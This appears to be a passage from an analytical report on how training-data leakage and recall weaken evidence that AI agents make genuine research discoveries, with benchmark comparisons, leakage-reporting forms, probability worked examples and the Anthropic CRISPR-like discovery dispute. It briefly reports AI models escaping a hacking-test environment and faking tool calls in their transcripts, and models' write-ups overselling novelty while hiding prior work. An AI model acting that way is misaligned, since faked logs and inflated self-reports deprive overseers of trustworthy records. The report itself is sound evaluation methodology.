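| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human records during the run | Record files and current pull requests | None |
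| Starting point | 3,500 steps; later waves built on earlier results | 3,290 steps |
| Human record | 2,990 | 2,600, claimed |
| Best result | 2,930, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,726, Claude Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 2,950, over about 8,200 runs | 3,234, after 185 experiments |

GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments and did much better in May, when it also had more time, human intervention and the chance to build on Claude's results. By the end of its first stretch of work in May, before the agents exchanged notes, it had only reached 3,296 steps. That is worse than its offline result in August, although it began the August run from a better script. So even for the same model, the comparison doesn't show how much access to the records helped.

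Agents can also reach the same score through quite different work. In August, Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps working offline, the same number Claude had reached in May when it could draw on other people's pull requests.

Bakouch's talk described a better design, with three levels of access: none, research papers only, and everything including the latest human records. Running the same model from the same starting script at each level would measure the effect of access, but not the effect of training data, which is the same at every level.

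### Ideas with no visible source

An agent's sources are easier to trace when it runs offline, because it can only have read the files it was given. Any other idea must come from the model or from its experiments. But the transcript usually can't show whether the model remembered an idea or worked it out, because either way the idea first appears as a sentence or a line of code that the model wrote.

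Numbers are sometimes an exception. In one of the August runs published by Prime Intellect, Kimi K3 wrote a small program to search for better coefficients for the Newton-Schulz iteration. The program produced values including 2.36300666, which Kimi K3 then tried in training. These coefficients made the strengths almost perfectly equal but gave a slightly worse loss. The transcript contains the whole derivation, so the tester can be confident that the model did not recall these numbers.

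In another run, Claude Opus 5 compared two versions of the iteration. The one it called the baseline used the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5, and the other used 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, which are Muon's original coefficients. Unless the original coefficients were also in the files Opus 5 had been given, it must have remembered them, because it is very unlikely to have reached the same three arbitrary numbers by reasoning. Remembering them is harmless here because the starting script already used Muon. A tester can search an agent's run for similarly arbitrary details from the target result.

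Most ideas in machine learning have no such fingerprint. If a model proposes normalising each row of the update after the iteration, it may be recalling NorMuon, adapting an older optimiser, or responding to what it saw in its experiments. Failed attempts leading up to the idea make it more plausible that the model derived it, but a model can also run experiments to test something it remembers. A recall probe would show only whether the model knew the method.

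Angulo and colleagues make the same distinction between leakage during the run and the four types that occur in training. Evidence of the first is in the transcript, which the tester owns, but detecting the others requires the training data or assumptions about how models memorise. Prime Intellect published full reasoning only for the models with open weights, so for most of the top models there is even less to search.

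The transcript may also be unreliable if an agent has broken out of its test environment. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped during a hacking test. Outside investigators estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool calls the agents had deliberately faked. The investigators found the fakes conspicuous and small in scale, but couldn't rule out successful tampering that had left no trace. Logs kept outside the agent's reach, such as a record of network traffic, provide an independent check on the transcript.

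### Scoring novelty

A novelty score avoids the question of where an idea came from and measures how much a solution differs from known ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, score each solution on two scales:

performance gain = the solution's score − the best known score

novelty = the distance from the solution to the most similar known solution

To measure the distance between two solutions, a language model first summarises each one and writes it as pseudocode. GPT-5 then compares them on six aspects of their method, scoring each from 0 (essentially the same) to 4 (a completely different approach). The distance is the total divided by 24, the maximum, and multiplied by 100. Scores of 2, 1, 0, 3, 1 and 1 give a distance of 8 ÷ 24 × 100 ≈ 33. A valid solution's novelty is its distance from the closest known solution, so a solution at distances of 33, 54 and 67 from three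 known solutions has a novelty of 33. An invalid solution gets a novelty of zero.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the distance ignores superficial changes. Over 50 comparisons, programs that used a different algorithm or implementation had an average distance of 9.75 from the original, while programs that differed only in details such as variable names averaged 1.00. Human raters agreed with the model about which of two programs was further from the original in six of eight cases, and in all of another three involving published research methods. This agreement is encouraging, but eleven cases are too few to justify relying on the distance in borderline cases.

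The larger difficulty is the list of known solutions. The InnoGym tasks have between one and seven each. If a tester scored Claude's May solution against only the record files available when the experiment began, Contra-Muon would look new, although Claude had copied it from a pull request. Conversely, an agent that independently reinvented a listed method would get a novelty score of zero. The score compares a solution with a list, so its value as evidence of invention depends on how thoroughly someone searched the literature to make that list.

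A single score for a whole solution can also hide a new component among many familiar ones. A speedrun solution may combine a dozen changes, so separately scoring each change that survived the removal test is more informative.

A high novelty score means little if the solution performs badly. The highest novelty score in the main InnoGym results, 83, went to a solution for classifying images of cells that got almost nothing right. When Zhang and colleagues told one agent to be innovative, its performance fell on all three tasks they tried, while its novelty rose on two and fell on the third. These agents used models from 2025, but the results resemble those from Prime Intellect's novelty wave.

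### The report to publish

Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields to accompany every published score. The first gives results for subgroups of the tasks, which an average can hide. The second describes the effort behind the score: the scaffold and its version, the budget, the number of attempts, and how the tester chose among them. The third covers the five types of leakage, each marked "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The fourth records whether others can generate fresh versions of the test once the current one has leaked.

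A tester who reports an answer as "unknown" should say why. The answer may be impossible to verify, the tester may not have checked, or the information may be confidential. A tester can rarely claim that leakage during the run is impossible to verify, because the transcripts are available.

The table applies the form to Fable 5's August result, using what Prime Intellect has published.

| Field | Entry |
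|---|---|
| Subgroups | None. The test is a single task about optimisers, so the score says nothing about other kinds of research |
| Effort | Claude Code at its "high" effort setting, version not listed in the results; 8.7 days on eight H200 processors; 811 experiments; about 800 million tokens; best of several starts, chosen after about 24 hours |
| Direct leakage | Unknown, not checked. The logs and solutions from the May runs were public, probably too late for Fable 5's training data |
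| Derivative leakage | Not controlled. Papers on related optimisers and the code of the original speedrun were public, and the test lets models use what they remember |
| Temporal leakage | Unknown, impossible to verify. Outsiders can't confirm when the training data ended or what later stages added |
| Distributional leakage | Not controlled. Prime Intellect reports no scores on altered versions of the task |
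| Acquired leakage | Unknown, not fully checked. The network was closed apart from calls to the model, and a monitor reviewed runs at first, but nobody reports searching the installed software for newer optimisers |
| Fresh versions | None. The rules and full records are public, so later models may have trained on them |

The entry for acquired leakage follows the rule set by Angulo and colleagues, who allow "controlled" only if the tester has dealt with answers in the files, answers on the web and escapes from the environment. This may seem harsh for such a well-isolated experiment, but their own example form, for a medical test, also falls short of the final rule. It is marked "controlled" with the network off and the transcripts reviewed, but it should say "unknown" because nobody monitored the boundary. Prime Intellect could probably settle its own entry by searching the software it installed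 and checking its traffic logs.

The form has no field for where the ideas came from, so for a research task the tester should attach a list of the components that mattered, with the source of each, the result of removing it and the outcome of any recall probe. For Claude's May solution, the tester would note that the agent imported Contra-Muon from a pull request after a restart. Readers could then see that the 2,930 steps are not evidence that Claude invented an optimiser.

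Current reports contain much less than this. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review 41 documents, 38 of which remained in the final count: 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and 7 reports by third parties. None addressed all five types of leakage. Only 13% fully described the effort behind the score, and none fully described a check for derivative leakage, the type that matters most for tests built on published research. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document, so some documents may describe other tests better.

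The two coders often disagreed about what a document disclosed. Angulo and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

They used a version of kappa that counts a near miss as partial agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items on the coding sheet, whereas one coder who repeated some of the work reached 0.84 against their own earlier answers.

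Kappa can be low even when coders usually agree, if one answer is much more common than the other. If each coder marks an item as absent in 90% of documents, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so 82% agreement gives a kappa of zero. This explains the low value for derivative leakage, which hardly any document mentioned. For acquired leakage, a measure less sensitive to rare answers also found poor agreement, so rarity doesn't explain the result. In 10 of the 18 remaining disagreements about acquired leakage, the coders differed on whether the system could have reached outside information.

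Angulo and colleagues have since replaced that judgement with explicit rules but have not yet tested them. Until someone does, a tester should state what the agent could access during the run, because a reader may interpret "controlled" differently.

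## Whether a remembered rediscovery counts as research skill

If a tester concludes that a successful agent remembered the target result, the value of that success depends on which part of research the test was meant to measure. A researcher has to come up with an idea, judge that it deserves time and money, make it work, and test it honestly enough to know whether it did. Memory can replace only some of these steps.

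### What memory replaces

An agent that remembers Muon as the method behind record 3 did not come up with the idea, and didn't have to judge it either, because it already knew that Muon had worked on this script. An agent that knows Muon only as one of many published optimisers needs judgement to choose it, because most of those optimisers would not have helped.

An agent that remembers a paper's method still has to write the implementation itself, unless it also remembers the code. Even then, it has to fit that code to the script it was given. An agent that remembers the published result can also tell when its own implementation is faulty. Human replicators have the same advantage, since they have read the paper.

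| Part of research | Agent knows the method from the literature | Agent also remembers that it worked on this task | Agent also remembers the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the idea | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Judging it promising | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Implementing it | Shown | Shown | Shown in part |
| Testing it honestly | Only the logs can show it | Only the logs can show it | Only the logs can show it |

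The table includes honest testing because a score shows little about it, with or without a leak. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the target paper in InnovationEval, yet Owen and Bye found that both models' write-ups oversold how novel the work was. The write-ups described in detail new mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had built on it.

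### Three views of a remembered success

On the strictest view, a remembered success doesn't count, because the test was meant to measure discovery. Owen and Bye say that their own task no longer tests whether a model can innovate once the model knows the answer. *InferenceBench*, a benchmark in which agents make a language model run faster, raises a similar worry about earlier benchmarks, where strong results "may reflect memorized recipes rather than genuine optimization".

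Its agents each get one H100 processor and two hours, and the best improvement over a naive baseline was 8.08-fold. These results are hard to interpret because free software for serving language models already includes many known ways to save time, so an agent could improve a lot on a naive program without a new idea.

The best argument for the strict view is that companies want to know whether agents can find improvements nobody has found yet, and remembering past answers doesn't help with that. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, agents that had done well with borrowed ideas could not improve on the baseline.

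On a more lenient view, a remembered rediscovery deserves partial credit, because making an idea work is hard even for an agent that remembers the answer. Zhao and colleagues call the ability to reproduce known results necessary but not sufficient for an autonomous research agent. Results from InnovationEval support their position, since models that had probably trained on the target paper still fell short of its result.

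Partial credit makes sense when interpreting an existing result, but it is a poor reason to tolerate leakage in a new test. A tester who wants to measure implementation can give every agent the paper, as PaperBench does. If only some agents remember the answer, their scores reflect differences in training data as well as in their ability to implement it.

On the most generous view, a remembered success counts fully for some purposes, because human researchers also work from the literature and employers care how much work gets done. *PostTrainBench* reflects this view. It gives an agent ten hours on one H100 to improve a small language model's score on a given test, such as the mathematics competition AIME. The agent is given no strategy but may search the web for one. Prime Intellect likewise meant its offline speedrun to include whatever the models remembered.

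This view is right about the literature but doesn't extend to the target result. A speedrun contestant who borrows a technique from work on another problem still has to find out whether it helps, whereas an agent that remembers the next record already has the solution to the problem it was set, as a human contestant would after seeing next month's records.

### New to the thinker or new to history

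The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished two ways an idea can be new. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before, and historically creative if nobody has had it before.

A rediscovery task can test only for Boden's first kind of novelty, an idea that is new to whoever has it, since someone has already published the target. The test is still useful, because an agent that found Muon without any knowledge of it would show much the same ability that Jordan showed in 2024, even though the technique was already known. InnovationEval defines novelty in almost the same words as Boden, requiring the technique to be novel to the model. If the model remembers Muon from its training data, the technique is new neither to the model nor to the world.

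An agent that produces a result nobody has had before cannot have remembered that result, although it may still have remembered every idea that went into it.

Boden's first sense is harder to apply to a language model than to a person. A model may have trained on a paper and retained too little to describe it, but enough to make it slightly more likely to produce the paper's idea. People can also forget where they read an idea and later take it for their own. If the purpose is to predict how the agent will do on unsolved problems, even a faint trace of the paper makes the result weaker evidence, because the agent will have no such trace of solutions to those problems.

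### How much a success should change the tester's mind

Suppose a skilled agent succeeds on a rediscovery task 60% of the time and an unskilled one 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the agent is skilled, divided by its probability if the agent is unskilled. For a success without leakage it is

0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12

A tester who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now think there is a 12 in 13 chance, or about 92%, that the agent is skilled.

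Now suppose that either agent can simply recall a working answer half the time, and otherwise has to manage without. The chances of success become

skilled: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80

unskilled: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525

The ratio falls to 0.80 ÷ 0.525, or about 1.5. The same tester should now put the chance that the agent has research skill at 60%, barely higher than before the test.

A failure is as informative as it was without the leak. An agent fails only if it neither recalls the answer nor finds it, so the chance of not recalling it appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels:

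(0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95) = 0.40 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.42

In both cases, an unskilled agent is therefore about 2.4 times as likely to fail as a skilled one, so a failure is equally strong evidence of lack of skill. But the tester will see fewer failures, because the unskilled agent now fails 47.5% of the time instead of 95%.

Even a small chance of recall does much of the damage:

| Chance of recalling a working answer | How strongly a success favours skill |
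|---|---|
| 0% | 12 to 1 |
| 10% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 25% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.1 to 1 |

The ratio was high at first because unskilled agents rarely succeeded. A 10% chance of recall nearly triples their success rate, from 5% to 14.5%, but raises that of skilled agents only from 60% to 64%.

Testing an agent on more tasks gives stronger evidence about its skill if its memory of one target is independent of its memory of the others. If the agent has a 50% chance of recalling each target, six successes on six such tasks favour skill by about 12 to 1, the same ratio as one success without leakage.

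Repeating a single task can be misleading. If the agent either remembers the answer on every attempt or never does, three successes out of three favour skill by only

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60³) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05³) ≈ 1.2

A perfect record over several runs is weaker evidence of skill than one success, because recall would produce reliable success. If an agent that remembered the answer could not fail, two successes and a failure would favour skill by about 61 to 1. Real recall is less reliable, so that ratio is an upper extreme, but a perfect record on one famous target should still make a tester suspicious.

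### When recall helps some agents more than others

These calculations assume that recall helps skilled and unskilled agents equally. That is reasonable if the agents remember complete, working code, but remembering only the idea helps good programmers most.

The next table separates skill at having ideas from skill at implementing them, again with invented numbers.

| Agent | Success without recalling the idea | Success after recalling it | Overall, if it recalls the idea half the time |
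|---|---|---|---|
| Good inventor, good programmer | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Poor inventor, good programmer | 5% | 90% | 47.5% |
| Poor inventor, poor programmer | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |

Between the two good programmers, a success favours the good inventor by 12 to 1 without leakage (60 ÷ 5), but by only 1.6 to 1 with it (75 ÷ 47.5). Between the two poor inventors, a success favours the good programmer by 5 to 1 without leakage and by 8.6 to 1 with it. Leakage therefore makes a success much weaker evidence of skill at invention, but stronger evidence of programming skill, because more of the agents get as far as having something to implement.

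The chance of recall can also differ between agents. Suppose the skilled agent is a large model that recalls a working answer 70% of the time, and the unskilled agent is a small model that recalls one 30% of the time. The skilled agent is then 2.6 times as likely to succeed (0.88 ÷ 0.335), but partly because it has the better memory. Now suppose the skilled model predates the target paper and so cannot recall it, while a newer, unskilled model recalls the answer 60% of the time. They succeed at nearly the same rate (60% and 62%), so a success is almost no evidence of skill.

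A tester also shouldn't assume that a model can recall everything it trained on. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* makes this point about ProgramBench, a benchmark Meta released in May 2026. The agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs are open source and include SQLite and FFmpeg, so models may well have trained on their code. Vetto argues that a model may still be unable to work back from a program's behaviour to its code. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often can't answer when asked what B is.

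Four leading agents used 23% to 34% of their actions to run the original program and see what it did. That fits Vetto's argument, although an agent that remembered the code would also have reason to check it. Vetto has a stake in the argument because it publishes similar tasks.

### Three uses of the same score

A remembered success can be harmless in one use and seriously misleading in another. Consider a company that sets a warning threshold for dangerous capability: it will take stronger precautions if a model succeeds on at least five of ten rediscovery tasks. With the original success rates of 60% and 5%, and treating the tasks as independent, the chances of error are:

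| Error | No leakage | Either agent recalls a working answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| An unskilled model crosses the threshold | Less than 0.01% | 68% |
| A skilled model stays below it | 17% | 0.6% |

Here the leak makes the company much less likely to miss a dangerous model. If a model stays below the threshold even with help from memory, the company has good reason to be reassured. But most unskilled models trigger a false alarm, which may lead to unnecessary delays and precautions.

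False alarms can also become a safety problem. Once an unskilled model has crossed the threshold, the company gets no new warning when a skilled one crosses it. If staff get used to attributing high scores to memory, they may also dismiss a later score that reflects real skill. A company that relies on overestimates being the safer error therefore has to act on the score as it stands or run a second test on targets the model can't have seen.

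Leakage biases tests toward the conclusion that an agent made an autonomous discovery. A tester who claims that an agent discovered a method, based on one success that memory could explain, is relying on odds of about 1.5 to 1. Whoever makes the claim has the burden of showing where the idea came from. Not finding a source is weak support for the claim if nobody searched thoroughly.

A forecast of faster research lies between these cases. Much research consists of applying known methods to new models and data, and an agent that does this well saves time whether or not it could have invented the methods. The mistake is to assume that the same gain applies to the rest of the work. Suppose agents do 60% of a team's work ten times as fast by reusing known methods, and can't help with the other 40%. The team then works

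1 ÷ (0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.2

times as fast, not ten times. Checking reduces this further. Owen and Bye concluded from the misleading write-ups in InnovationEval that a human would have to check all of an AI's research carefully. If that takes a tenth of the time the team originally needed, the speedup falls to about 1.8.

Leakage can distort a forecast's trend even more than its level. Suppose three successive models would each succeed 5% of the time without recalling an answer, but the chance that they recall a working one rises from zero to 25% and then 50% as more people write about the targets. Their measured success rates would be 5%, about 29% and 52.5%, although all three would still succeed only 5% of the time on new problems. A forecaster who mistook this rise for rapid progress in research would expect the next model to do better still.

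Excluding every result that might involve memory would understate how much models have improved. If later models could implement remembered ideas that earlier ones could not, they have become more useful, and a forecast should include that improvement.

### PreTrainBench and open access to recipes

PreTrainBench is a test case for these positions because, like its sister benchmark PostTrainBench, it allows agents to use the internet. Critics have objected that it rewards reusing known recipes.

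The objection is correct if someone reads a high score as evidence of invention. With open web access, even an agent that doesn't remember a recipe can look it up. In the three-agent example, every agent would then have the idea, and the success rates would become 90%, 90% and 10%. A good programmer would be nine times as likely to succeed as a poor one, regardless of how good either was at inventing.

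Open access is a reasonable trade-off if the goal is to measure how well agents can train models with everything now available. It also makes comparisons between models fairer in one respect, since an older model can look up what a newer one learned in training. The remaining differences come from choosing among recipes, adapting them to the hardware and time limit, and running experiments carefully, which is much of what human engineers do.

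The defence is weaker if the recipe fits the benchmark too closely. If someone published a script tuned for exactly the model, processor and time limit in the test, an agent that downloaded it would show little beyond an ability to search. The defence also does not cover finding the answers to the questions used to score the finished model. In PostTrainBench, for example, an agent that trained its model on the AIME problems used for scoring would raise the score without making the model better at mathematics.

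Critics and defenders could settle part of their disagreement by running the same agents at several levels of access, as Bakouch proposed for the speedrun, and then on a model or dataset that has no tuned recipe. If an agent scored about as well on the unfamiliar version, that would show it can adapt what it finds, but not that it can invent. Testing for invention would require checking the ideas themselves.

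### The dispute over Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery

A dispute in biology raises the same questions about a result that no one was supposed to have found before. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

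*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search, relying on Anthropic's own account. The team's only brief was to search 1.9 billion protein clusters for reverse transcriptase systems that nobody had described. Agents built on Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partners, and filed 19 reports for people to review. The repeats turned up outside the main line of the search, when an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". After working out how many repeats there were and whether they matched any known system, the agent looked for earlier reports of them in published papers.

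Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already made the finding. He says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*). *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) reports that he kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

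Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment, according to Recul.

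Boden's distinction separates whether a finding was new to history from whether it was new to the agent that made it. If Mestre did describe the system in 2022, the finding was not new to history, whether or not he published it, but it could still have been new to Claude. The agent's literature search could not have settled whether the finding was new to history, because an unpublished dissertation would not have been in the literature.

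The similarity between the two findings is weak evidence that one came from the other, because Mestre and the agents were studying the same viruses, and anyone who looked closely at that stretch of DNA could have seen the repeats. With Muon, by contrast, three arbitrary coefficients can identify a copy. Stronger evidence here would be a shared detail that the DNA doesn't determine, such as Mestre's name for the system, an unusual way of dividing it into groups, or a mistake.

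A tester could probe Mythos 5 for recall of such details. Mestre would choose them from his drafts, and the tester would mix them with control details from other unpublished work that nobody had shown to Claude. If the model did no better on Mestre's details than on the controls, that would support Anthropic's denial but not prove it. The probe would not show whether humans had directed the model.

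Outsiders would need the exact brief and the logs, including those of any earlier searches, to judge this. The 21.5 hours without human input cover only the search. People had already chosen the enzyme family and the database, and Anthropic describes a single team that works on everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. Expert knowledge may have reached the agents through their training as well as through the brief. Recul reports that Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and called such systems "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

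Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gives the agents more credit. He thinks it is a real change that an agent took a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data. His view is best supported by the brief, which, as Constantin describes it, asked for new enzyme systems, not repeats. An agent still had to notice the repeats and decide they were worth reporting.

Of the four parts of research skill, the agents have the strongest claim to the sorting and analysis, which would have taken people far longer. That work has value even if Mestre was first. The agents also deserve credit for noticing the pattern, unless information from Mestre or from Anthropic's scientists led them to it. Whether they judged well is still open, because nobody knows what the system does, and human scientists ran the laboratory tests. The claim that the agents worked "autonomously" needs the most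 evidence, and so far the public has mainly Anthropic's account of the search and Mestre's account of work that outsiders can't yet read.
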